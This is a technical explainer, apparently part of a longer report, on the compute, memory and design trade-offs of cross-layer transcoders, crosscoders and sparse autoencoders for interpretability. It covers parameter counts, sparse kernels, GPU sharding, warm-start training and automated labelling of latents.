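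$$z^{\ell} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,j\to\ell}\,z^{j}$$

Some implementations also add biases.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. The nodes are active latents, and the edges are their effects on one another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of length seven containing only latents for Copenhagen. The CLT reduced these to latents in layer 1, which leaves far less for a person to read.

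### Counting the weights

A CLT with n latents at each of L layers has L encoders. The latents at the first layer need L decoders, those at the second need L − 1, and those at the last need one, for a total of L(L + 1)/2. Every encoder and decoder has dn weights, so the CLT has

$$dn\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right) = \frac{L(L+3)}{2}\,dn$$

Separate transcoders have 2Ldn weights, so a CLT of the same width is (L + 3)/4 times as large.

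The table applies this to four CLTs. Teams have trained two of them, for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B, and Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of the other two. The last column assumes 16 bytes per weight, as for Adam at 32-bit precision.

| Language model | Layers | Latents per layer | Weights, separate transcoders | Weights, CLT | Ratio | CLT training state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 20 billion | 4.75 | 0.33 TB |
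| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | about 77,000 | 9.2 billion | 67 billion | 7.25 | 1.1 TB |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32,768 | 9.7 billion | 94 billion | 9.75 | 1.5 TB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | about 119,000 | 36 billion | 403 billion | 11.25 | 6.5 TB |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Llama-3.2-1B is 16 times as large as the model itself, and the one for Qwen3-8B is 11 times as large as its model. A CLT for Gemma 2 9B would need at least 81 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its training state.

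A crosscoder without the causal restriction has 2Ldn weights, the same as L separate SAEs of width n. But it has only n latents, compared with Ln across the SAEs. For the crosscoder to be worthwhile, each of its latents has to replace many SAE latents.

### What sparse kernels change

A CLT's decoders account for nearly all of its arithmetic, so skipping inactive latents saves much more than it does in an SAE. A dense training step uses two multiplications for each encoder, to score the latents and to compute the weight gradient. It uses three for each decoder. The FLOPs per token are

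$$4Ldn + 3L(L+1)\,dn = (3L+7)\,Ldn$$

compared with 10Ldn for separate transcoders. On Qwen3-8B, the CLT therefore needs 11.5 times as much arithmetic.

With sparse kernels such as OpenAI's, the decoders' term shrinks from 3L(L + 1)dn to 3L(L + 1)dk, where k is the average number of active latents per layer. The term still grows with the square of L, but it adds little because k is much smaller than n. At ten active latents per layer on Qwen3-8B, the decoders' share of the FLOPs falls from 97% to under 1%. The total falls from 556 billion to 19.5 billion FLOPs per token, a 28-fold reduction, compared with at most five- or sixfold for a single-layer SAE. The new total is slightly more than the roughly 16 billion FLOPs of a forward pass through the language model.

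McDougall and colleagues describe the same scaling for Gemma Scope 2. Parameters and naive FLOPs grow with the square of the number of layers, but their variant of the sparse kernels makes effective FLOPs grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of weights in memory, so the team split the decoders across many devices and kept few copies of the dictionary.

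Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It has weakly causal crosscoders for all five model sizes, each covering four layers at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. With latents spread evenly over the four layers, such a crosscoder has 1.75 times as many weights as four separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. A CLT covering all 62 layers of the 27B model would have 16.25 times as many weights as separate transcoders. Even with only 16,384 latents per layer, it would have 177 billion weights.

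The choice of kernel also affects speed. Lindsey and colleagues benchmarked sparse decoders on about a million tokens, with 128 active latents per token. The forward pass took 0.84 seconds with the fastest decoders and 8.35 seconds with the slowest. The fastest ran at about 95% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows. For the backward pass, a kernel from Meta's xformers library took half as long as OpenAI's.

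### Dividing a CLT among GPUs

Under tensor sharding, the GPUs have to add up their partial reconstructions. With separate transcoders, a GPU can hold latents from a single layer and exchange only that layer's reconstruction. A CLT's latents write to many layers, so the GPUs exchange reconstructions for all of them. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that a CLT needs the same FLOPs per accelerator as separate transcoders but L times the network bandwidth, where L is the number of layers. On Qwen3-8B, the reconstructions of all layers for 8,192 tokens take 2.4 gigabytes at 16 bits.

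Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance avoided this exchange when they trained their CLT on Qwen3-8B in 2026. They divide the encoders by latent and the decoders by coordinate. Their activation rule, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the K highest-scoring latents across all layers, where K is 360, or an average of ten per layer. A step works as follows:

1. Every GPU receives the same tokens and computes scores for its own latents at all layers. The score used for ranking is a latent's activation multiplied by the combined length of its decoder vectors.
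2. For each token, each GPU shares its K highest scores. The K-th highest score among all of these is the cutoff.
3. Each GPU keeps its latents at or above the cutoff and sends them to the others as a short list of values, tokens, latents and layers.
4. Each GPU uses the full list to compute its own slice of the reconstruction at every layer.
5. The GPUs compute the error on their slices and add up the resulting losses, which takes one number per token.

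The selection is exact. If too many latents are active at some layer, the program switches to dense arithmetic for that layer.

Sharing candidates in the second step is the main remaining source of communication between GPUs. If all 128 GPUs in the team's timing test shared one copy of the CLT, they would exchange 46,080 candidate scores per token. The final list has 360 entries, and it replaces reconstructions containing 147,456 numbers.

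On those 128 GPUs, the new method shortened a step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, making it 2.9 times as fast. Communication time fell by 67% and computing time by 65%. Much of the gain came from dividing the decoders differently, which alone cut the step to 0.552 seconds with the arithmetic still dense. Skipping the inactive latents then sped up the step by only another factor of 1.6, although by the team's formulas it cuts the FLOPs by a factor of about 56. That factor is larger than the 28 above because the auxiliary loss for dead latents requires a second decoding. Most of the remaining time must therefore go to something other than multiplication, such as selecting latents and moving data.

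With a fixed K, the program also doesn't have to monitor L0 to determine when to switch to sparse decoding. The library by Draye and colleagues does this for JumpReLU, switching at about 100 active latents for the width of their Llama-3.2-1B run.

### What training runs have cost

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs for two open models, assuming that H100s run at 50% of their peak rate. A CLT with 2 million latents in total for Gemma 2 2B, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 210 GPU-hours. One with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 3,844 GPU-hours. The dense formula above gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ and 7.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, within 4% of their figures, so their estimates include no saving from sparse kernels.

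At $2 per GPU-hour, the two runs would cost about $420 and $7,700. The larger one would use about 1.6% of the compute Google used to train Gemma 2 9B, whereas a million-latent SAE at one layer used about 0.2%. Most academic groups would have more trouble getting access to 81 or more GPUs with fast connections than raising $7,700.

Anthropic's own CLTs were larger. The biggest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while the biggest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic had not implemented sparse kernels or divided the decoders by coordinate, though it described both as possible improvements.

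Draye and colleagues trained their CLT for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, using one server with eight H100s. That is 136 GPU-hours, or about $270. If every step was dense, each GPU averaged about 72 trillion FLOPs per second, or about 7% of its 16-bit peak. The rate was lower if the library switched to sparse decoding partway through. At the same speed, training on 3 billion tokens would take about a week.

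Zhuo and colleagues trained each of their CLTs on 3.2 billion tokens. If a timed step covers 8,192 tokens, training one takes about 39 hours on 128 GPUs (4,900 GPU-hours), compared with 111 hours for the older layout. Training probably takes somewhat longer in practice, because more latents are active early in the runs.

Supplying the activations also takes more memory than for an SAE. On Qwen3-8B, the MLP inputs and outputs for each token come to 72 vectors, or 590 kilobytes at 16 bits per value. The team's buffer of only 163,840 tokens would take 97 gigabytes.

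### Dead latents and failed sparsity targets

A dead latent wastes more memory in a CLT than in an SAE. On Qwen3-8B, it takes up an average of 19.5 vectors instead of two. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, 3.2% of latents were dead with Cross-Layer TopK and 41.2% with JumpReLU. If the dead latents were spread evenly over the layers, the JumpReLU CLT would have wasted about 39 billion weights.

The JumpReLU run also ended with 452 active latents (L0) instead of the target of 360. It left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.1% for Cross-Layer TopK. The team used a penalty that weakens as L0 approaches the target, so the reconstruction loss outweighed the penalty before L0 reached 360. Lowering L0 too quickly killed many latents, and finding a suitable schedule took repeated runs.

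A CLT that kept exactly ten latents at every layer had only 3.0% dead latents and left 27.6% of the variance unexplained, so selecting latents across layers does not explain the difference in dead latents. Cross-Layer TopK does allocate active latents better. It activated 12 to 14 in most middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, and fewer than one on average in the last layer. Reconstruction improved in the first 27 layers and got worse in the last nine.

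JumpReLU gave the best cross-layer transcoders in Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 tests on GPT-2, but it needed more tuning than TopK. When one run takes thousands of GPU-hours, TopK's need for fewer tuning runs may matter more than a small difference in quality.

### Are CLTs better for the money?

Researchers use two scores to compare attribution graphs. Each graph contains error nodes, which represent the part of the MLP outputs that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from somewhere other than an error node, with more weight given to influential nodes.

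Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with separate transcoders that had the same total number of latents, 10 million. On an example prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the transcoders, but completeness was similar (0.80 and 0.78). On another prompt, the average path length from input to output was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the transcoders. But the CLT had about five times as many weights. When the team matched training costs instead, CLTs did better on some metrics and about equally well on others, even without sparse kernels.

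Lindsey and colleagues also found that CLTs outperformed separate transcoders on GPT-2 when both had the same number of parameters, though the separate transcoders were not dramatically worse. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so a CLT for it has 3.75 times as many parameters as transcoders of the same width. In a deeper model, each CLT latent needs more parameters, so the same total allows fewer latents. The Qwen3-8B results don't show whether the advantage holds at 36 layers, because they compare CLTs only with other CLTs.

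At large compute budgets, a crosscoder covering all 18 layers of a model needed about twice the training FLOPs of separate SAEs to reach the same loss in 2024 experiments by Lindsey and colleagues. This loss counts a latent's activity at every layer where it writes. When the team instead counted each active latent once for the whole model, the crosscoder gave a far more concise description than the SAEs at equal compute.

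The team also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. Loss changed steadily as the window widened, so no narrow window gave most of the benefit. Weakly causal crosscoders needed slightly fewer FLOPs than unrestricted ones for the same loss, but three to four times as many latents. The team thought that weakly causal crosscoders with sparse kernels might outperform separate SAEs on compute as well.

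*fmxcoders* (2026) questions how much standard crosscoders combine layers. Their decoder vectors have substantial length at many layers, but only one or two layers effectively drive the average latent's activation. If that holds generally, a team trains L encoder vectors per latent but mostly uses one or two of them.

### When a shorter circuit is the wrong one

Shorter paths help only if they match the language model's own computation. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the two XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. They trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on it. The CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly, but under enough pressure towards sparsity it never used a second-layer latent.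 Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so the resulting graph has one step instead of the network's two.

The training objective encourages one latent to write to several layers instead of using a separate latent for each. Under TopK, an active latent counts once toward the limit however many layers it writes to. Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of the latent's decoder vectors after they are joined into one long vector. Writing equally strongly to 16 layers therefore incurs four times the penalty of writing to one, whereas 16 separate latents would incur 16 times the penalty.

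The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody knows their true circuits. On GPT-2 small, the team's CLT had over three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while jointly trained separate transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers, whereas influence built up steadily with depth in the graphs from separate transcoders.

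The CLTs for Qwen3-8B did not concentrate their active latents in the first layer as much, so the pattern varies with the model or the training method. However, the number of active latents doesn't show where the influence in a graph comes from. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in the Copenhagen example. The separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph does not show this.

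### Cheaper designs

A skip transcoder adds a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output, so the latents only have to reconstruct what a linear map can't. The connection adds d² weights per layer, which increases the parameter count of a Llama-3.2-1B transcoder with 65,536 latents by under 2%. The connection could also carry a latent's output forward through later layers, which would give some of the effect of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with few added parameters.

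Results so far conflict on whether skip connections help. McDougall and colleagues found that they reduced reconstruction error for both transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). On one prompt for Gemma 3 1B, skip connections also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence, though the CLTs still needed fewer than the transcoders. In 2025 tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues also found lower error, but replacement scores were generally no better and often worse. They suspect the linear skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers.

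Another option is to share decoders. In an incremental CLT, each layer has one encoder and one decoder, and a latent's activity at a layer is the sum of contributions from that layer's encoder and all earlier ones. This takes the same number of weights and FLOPs as separate transcoders. On GPT-2, it performed about as well as separate transcoders of equal size. With a skip connection, it was comparable to a CLT with the same number of parameters.

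Ameisen and colleagues suggest giving each latent a single decoder vector and learning one linear map between each pair of layers, shared by all latents. For Qwen3-8B at the width above, this would take about 20 billion weights instead of 94 billion. They had not tested whether this design keeps the benefits of a full CLT.

Limiting what the dictionaries have to represent can save even more. Hu and colleagues trained transcoder adapters at each layer to represent only how fine-tuning changed the MLPs, and these needed about a tenth as many active latents as typical transcoders. The adapters for a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers have 10.7 billion weights, whereas a CLT of the same width would have 180 billion. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the team used attribution graphs to trace hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 latents, 2.5% of the total. Removing those latents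 from the adapters more than halved response length without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

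## How much is saved by starting from an existing dictionary?

Training a cross-layer transcoder from random weights can take thousands of GPU-hours, and even a single-layer SAE may need billions of tokens. A warm start begins from the weights of an existing dictionary instead. Memory and compute per token stay the same, so a warm start saves compute only if the new dictionary needs fewer tokens. In the best-documented case, adapting a base model's SAE to the chat version took 1/160 as many tokens as training a new one. Evidence for other kinds of warm start is weaker.

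### From one layer to its neighbours

Each layer only adds to the residual stream. If the additions are short compared with the stream, its direction hardly changes. For example, an addition that is a fifth as long as the stream and at right angles to it turns the stream by only 11 degrees. Activations that point in similar directions get similar scores from an encoder, so they tend to activate the same latents.

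Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, build on earlier experiments in which SAEs transferred to both earlier and later layers of the same model. Reconstruction got worse as the layers got further apart, and the loss of quality rose with the angle between their activations. Instead of copying weights from layer to layer, the team then trained one SAE for each group of similar layers:

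1. Using 10 million tokens, the program measures the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers.
2. Each layer starts as its own group. The program repeatedly merges the two groups whose most dissimilar layers are closest in angle.
3. The team chooses the smallest number of groups for which the largest angular distance within a group, averaged over groups, is below 0.2. On the usual scale, where opposite directions are at distance 1, this is 36 degrees.
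4. Each group's SAE trains on 1 billion activations, taken from randomly chosen layers in the group.

Each group's SAE is trained on no more activations than an SAE for a single layer would be, so training compute falls in proportion to the number of SAEs. The table compares the grouped SAEs with a set of narrower SAEs, one per layer, that takes the same compute to train.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved, as published | Compute saved, with last layer | Unexplained variance, grouped | Unexplained variance, narrower SAEs |
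|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 35% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 50% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 48% | 18.2% | 18.8% |

The last layer needs its own SAE because its activations are close to the form the model uses to predict a word. The published savings appear to exclude that SAE, and the fifth column shows the savings with it included.

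Grouping left about 1.5 percentage points more variance unexplained than training a full-width SAE for every layer. Automated interpretability scores differed only slightly, though the team scored just 64 latents per SAE. Grouping also did better than the narrower SAEs on next-token prediction, where replacing activations with reconstructions raised the model's loss by 16 to 21% less. On Pythia-160M, however, evenly spaced groups did better on next-token prediction than groups chosen by angle.

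Training one SAE for a group of layers also leaves fewer latents to store and label. The experiments covered only TopK SAEs on models with up to a billion parameters, so it is uncertain how many layers of a much larger model could share an SAE.

### From a base model to its chat version

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model with a relatively short period of further training. If this training changes the weights only a little, most of the base model's directions should still exist in the chat model.

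In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and of its chat version. When they inserted the base model's SAE into the chat model, the next-token loss was nearly the same as with the chat model's own SAE, though more latents were active. They found similar results on the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

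These tests left out activations with unusual norms, which the swapped SAEs reconstructed very badly. Such activations come from less than 1% of tokens, mostly beginning-of-text markers and newlines. To improve their reconstruction, the team fine-tuned the Mistral base SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model. Even with the unusual activations included, the fine-tuned SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it had fewer active latents.

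The saving in time is smaller than the 160-fold saving in tokens. Fine-tuning used batches of 256 tokens instead of 4,096, so it needed a tenth as many updates. On the same example chip as before, training from scratch would take about 8 hours and fine-tuning about 6 minutes, an 80-fold saving.

Replaying activations achieves some of this saving without a warm start. Koriagin and colleagues did this and needed only 160 million unique activations to train a dictionary of similar width on Llama-3.1-8B. If that number is also enough for Mistral, the warm start reduces harvesting 32-fold compared with a run from scratch that replays activations.

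The transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different. Comparing the two models' weights takes little compute, so it is a sensible first check.

Kissane and colleagues evaluated the fine-tuned SAE on ordinary text and didn't test whether its latents were as interpretable as those of an SAE trained from scratch. They also compared the original base and chat SAEs on answers that the chat model wrote to about 50 instructions. Both SAEs reconstructed these answers less well than ordinary text, but the base SAE did about as well as the chat SAE.

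Other teams have used base-model SAEs on chat models without any fine-tuning:

- On Gemma 2 2B, replacing activations with reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE increased the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024).
- In the Llama Scope test, He and colleagues measured an increase of 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the instruction-tuned one for a wide SAE at layer 15. They caution that the SAE may not fit the tuned model better, because the chat tasks may simply be less sensitive to reconstruction errors.
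- OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's base model and applied it to post-trained versions, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned every chat-model dictionary from its base-model counterpart, using user prompts from two public datasets and responses generated by the Gemma chat models. They say that starting from the base dictionaries sped up convergence and made it easier to reach the intended sparsity. This approach also lets researchers directly compare a latent before and after chat training.

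Training the chat versions from scratch would have roughly doubled the estimated $300,000 of compute for the suite's single-layer dictionaries. If fine-tuning took 1/160 as much compute as training from scratch, as a simple token count for Mistral suggests, it would have cost about $2,000. But the paper doesn't give the number of fine-tuning tokens, and generating responses is much slower per token than processing existing text.

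### From single-layer to multi-layer dictionaries

A warm start could save the most compute on multi-layer dictionaries because they take the most to train. McDougall and colleagues first tried joining latents from several single-layer SAEs into one dictionary. The combined dictionary contained several latents for the same concept, which a multi-layer dictionary is meant to avoid.

They developed a procedure that skips the duplicates:

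1. Train the single-layer SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, which encourages the latents with the lowest numbers to be the most useful.
2. Starting from the earliest layer, choose a prefix of latents, meaning the first so many in the SAE's numbering.
3. For each chosen latent, find the most similar latent in each later layer's SAE and mark it as taken.
4. Move to the next layer and choose its first latents, skipping those already marked.
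5. Use the chosen latents to initialise the multi-layer dictionary. Set the target L0 to the sum of the numbers of active latents they contributed in their original SAEs.
6. Train the whole dictionary while lowering the target L0 to its final value over 50,000 steps.

The similarity in the third step is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. It measures how strongly the direction the earlier latent writes would activate the later one. Two latents can therefore count as duplicates even if their decoder vectors differ somewhat.

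Lowering L0 gradually keeps training stable, because the chosen latents together are more active than the final dictionary should be, and imposing the final limit at once would suddenly switch many of them off. With the suite's usual batches of 4,096 tokens, the reduction alone would take about 205 million tokens, far more than the 5 million used for the adjustment on Mistral.

McDougall and colleagues say the procedure reduced elapsed training time, because single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to spread over many chips. But they don't report training times with and without it, so the size of the saving is unknown. The procedure also requires existing single-layer SAEs, so a team that needs only the multi-layer dictionary would have to include the cost of training them.

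For one crosscoder, the team tracked the average cosine similarity between the decoder vectors and their starting values. It fell during training but was still "fairly high" at the end, which they take as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations of the final ones. This is weak evidence, because latents can also stay close to a poor starting point. Many of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder latents, for example, stayed close to the random directions they started from. A stronger test would be to train a second crosscoder from random weights and compare the two dictionaries' latents, reconstruction error and training time.

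### From a narrow dictionary to a wider one

A team could also copy all the latents of a narrow dictionary, add new random ones and continue training. There is little evidence on how much compute this saves.

The possible saving depends on whether the narrow dictionary already exists. If the compute needed for convergence grows with width to the power 1.65, as it did for GPT-4 dictionaries, training the narrow dictionary takes 32% of the compute needed for one twice as wide and 10% of that for one four times as wide. A team that must first train the narrow dictionary gains only if the warm start saves more compute than this. Widening fourfold lowers that threshold, but the new dictionary then inherits only a quarter of its latents.

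Stitching experiments show why the copied latents may not all suit a wider dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) moved latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one, which it calls stitching, and measured the change in error. Latents whose cosine similarity to the narrow SAE's latents was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they contained information that the narrow SAE lacked. More similar latents tended to increase the error because they duplicated what was already there. Using them required removing the matching latents from the narrow SAE.

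In some cases, a broad latent in the narrow SAE had split into two more specific ones in the wide SAE. A warm start would give the wide dictionary the broad latent, and training would have to change it or add the specific ones beside it. The warm-started dictionary might therefore end up with different latents from one trained from scratch. The stitching experiments compared trained SAEs, so they don't show whether copying latents would have shortened training.

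The first latents of a Matryoshka dictionary form a narrower dictionary, so one training run can supply several widths. For dictionaries with 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 latents, all trained on the same number of tokens, training only the widest and using its prefixes would save at most 24% of the training compute. The extra compute for the nested loss would offset some of that saving. McDougall and colleagues used a Matryoshka loss in Gemma Scope 2 but still trained a separate dictionary for each width.

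### A short final fine-tune on the model's predictions

A warm start can also change the training objective. An SAE normally learns to reconstruct activations, but small errors in some directions change the language model's predictions far more than equal errors in others. End-to-end training, which Apollo Research proposed in 2024, addresses this by inserting the reconstruction into the model and penalising the change in the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

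To avoid the expense of training this way throughout, Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction and switched to a combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{KL}}$$

The program recalculates α for each batch, which makes the two terms equal in size and keeps the total on the same scale as the original loss. Settings such as the sparsity penalty can therefore stay roughly the same, even though the unadjusted losses differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer.

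The final stage removed 20 to 50% of the extra next-token loss caused by inserting the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and 500 million training tokens in total, training this way matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents in about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and hadn't fully converged, so very sparse dictionaries may need more tokens or a different learning rate.

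The saving could be more than half the time, because Karvonen ran the whole language model even during the first stage, although the activations came from a middle layer. If the first stage stops the forward pass at that layer, each end-to-end token takes about eight times as much language-model compute as a first-stage token, assuming end-to-end training needs two forward passes and a backward pass that takes as much compute as two more. The estimates below also include 12dn FLOPs per token for training the SAE.

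| Training on Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | Compute compared with reconstruction only |
|---|---|
| 500 million tokens, all end-to-end | 5.1 times |
| 500 million tokens, last 25 million end-to-end | 1.21 times |
| 4 billion tokens, last 25 million end-to-end | 1.03 times |

The final stage therefore adds very little to a long run but noticeably more to a short one. During end-to-end training, the program also can't shuffle activations from different documents, because the language model has to process each text in order. The lack of shuffling matters much less over 25 million tokens than over a full run.

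A rank-2 adapter, a very small adjustment to each of the SAE's weight matrices, gave more than half the improvement of fine-tuning all the weights. Another option is to leave the SAE unchanged and fine-tune the language model around it with small adapters. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025), this reduced the extra loss by 30 to 55% with Gemma Scope SAEs, but the dictionary then describes a slightly altered model. Karvonen found that combining several corrections gave little further benefit, which suggests that they fix much the same error.

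Better predictions didn't reliably make the latents more useful. In benchmark tests, fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at identifying known concepts with single latents and at changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others, but worse at removing unwanted correlations from a classifier. Results for TopK SAEs changed less and were inconsistent. This final fine-tuning stage makes most sense for circuit analysis, where reconstruction errors can hide important steps.

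### Does an inherited dictionary miss new concepts?

Any dictionary trained from a warm start may keep its old latents and fail to learn concepts that are new to the target. Short fine-tuning makes this more likely for rare concepts. A concept that appears on one token in a million comes up about 5 times in 5 million tokens, compared with 800 times in 800 million. Missing it would barely affect explained variance or average next-token loss, the measures that most transfer studies report.

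Some evidence suggests that starting points have lasting effects. Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs had similar next-token loss to SAEs trained end-to-end from the start, but scored noticeably higher on several benchmarks. The two methods probably found different latents, although they ended with the same kind of objective. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing only the initialisation of GPT-2 SAEs, with the same training data in the same order, reduced the median number of live latents from 2,864 to 2,106 and increased unexplained variance by about a tenth.

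The starting point doesn't always determine the outcome, however. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used SAE decoders to initialise a slower method of dictionary learning, which finds each sample's active latents by repeated optimisation instead of with an encoder. It scored the dictionaries on how well they matched known concepts, with 1 being a perfect match. With a TopK decoder as the starting point, the score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds. With random weights, it started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Both starts eventually led to equally good dictionaries, so the warm start saved time without lowering quality. But this was a small problem, and training continued until the results converged, whereas warm starts on language models are meant to avoid long training.

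To test for missing concepts, a team first needs a list of concepts that are new in the target model. It can find candidates by training a crosscoder on both the base and the chat model and selecting the latents whose decoder vectors are long for the chat model and close to zero for the base model. Some of these are false alarms. The sparsity penalty can shrink the base model's decoder vector to zero even when the base model has the concept, or the crosscoder can represent the same concept in the base model with other latents.

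*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) introduces a check for both problems, called latent scaling. For each candidate latent, it finds the multiple of the latent's chat-model contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then divides this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio close to zero means the base model contains little of the concept. A latent counts as new only if the ratio is below 0.5 for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and below 0.2 for the part it misses.

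With that list, the test of a warm start could proceed as follows:

1. Train two chat-model dictionaries from scratch with different random seeds, and adapt a third from the base model.
2. For each new concept, check whether each dictionary has a latent that is active on the same tokens.
3. Compare the share of new concepts found by the adapted dictionary with the shares found by the other two.
4. Add latents for the missing concepts to the adapted dictionary, as in stitching, and measure whether its error falls on text where those concepts occur.

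The second dictionary trained from scratch is essential because latents differ so much between random seeds, as Yeung's tests showed, that one may be missing for reasons unrelated to the warm start. The team should also group the results by how often each concept occurs, because a short fine-tune is most likely to miss rare concepts. Neither Kissane and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues report a test of this kind.

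Keeping a dictionary fixed is sometimes an advantage. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses unchanged Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to study Gemma 3 1B after fine-tuning on four tasks. Because the SAEs stay fixed, any change in a latent's activity must come from the language model. But an unchanged SAE has no latent for a concept that first appears during fine-tuning. Such a concept can only show up as unusual activity in old latents or as a larger reconstruction error, so the error needs monitoring too.

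## What does it cost to label and score millions of latents?

A sparse dictionary is a numbered list of vectors, and nothing in the list shows whether latent 24,047, for example, represents a city or a coding bug. Some uses, such as training a classifier on the latents, don't require labels, but searching the dictionary for a concept or reading an attribution graph does. At one minute each, a person would need about eight years of full-time work to label a million latents, so teams use language models instead.

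The usual procedure has three stages:

1. A program runs the language model and the dictionary over a large text and records passages on which each latent is active.
2. A second language model, the explainer, reads some of these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A scorer, usually also a language model, uses the description to predict where the latent is active in passages that the explainer hasn't seen.

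OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced this approach for individual neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) adapted it to SAEs and made the scoring much cheaper.

### Collecting the passages

Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens. For a dictionary with a million latents in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, running the model and encoder over that many tokens would take about 7 minutes on the earlier example chip. But saving every latent's value on every token, including the zeros, would take 21 terabytes at 16 bits per value.

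The library by Draye and colleagues avoids this by keeping only the best examples as it goes:

1. Each worker holds some of the encoder vectors on its GPU and computes those latents' activations over the whole stream of text.
2. For each latent, the GPU keeps a running list of the K passages with the strongest activations and updates it as new text arrives.
3. During the same pass, the worker also builds a summary of each latent, such as the tokens that activate it most.
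4. Each worker writes to its own database, and the program merges the databases at the end. This avoids writing millions of small files.

The lists take little memory. With 100 entries per latent, each holding a 4-byte activation and an 8-byte position in the text, a million latents need 1.2 gigabytes.

However, the strongest examples alone can mislead the explainer. For one latent, Paulo and colleagues got a description about buffers and protective barriers from the top examples. Examples from the whole range of activations showed that the latent also responded to "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader description raised accuracy on one test from 0.80 to 0.95. For another latent, the top examples worked much better than the wider sample. On average the wider sample did better, so a program should keep some random examples too.

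Saving all the nonzero activations lets researchers choose examples later. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this in *Circuit Insights* for transcoders with 16,000 latents per layer on Gemma 2 2B. Processing 24 million tokens took about 5 hours on one A100 and produced about 12 gigabytes per layer, or about 500 bytes per token. The size depends on L0 and the number of tokens, so a wider dictionary with the same L0 needs little extra space.

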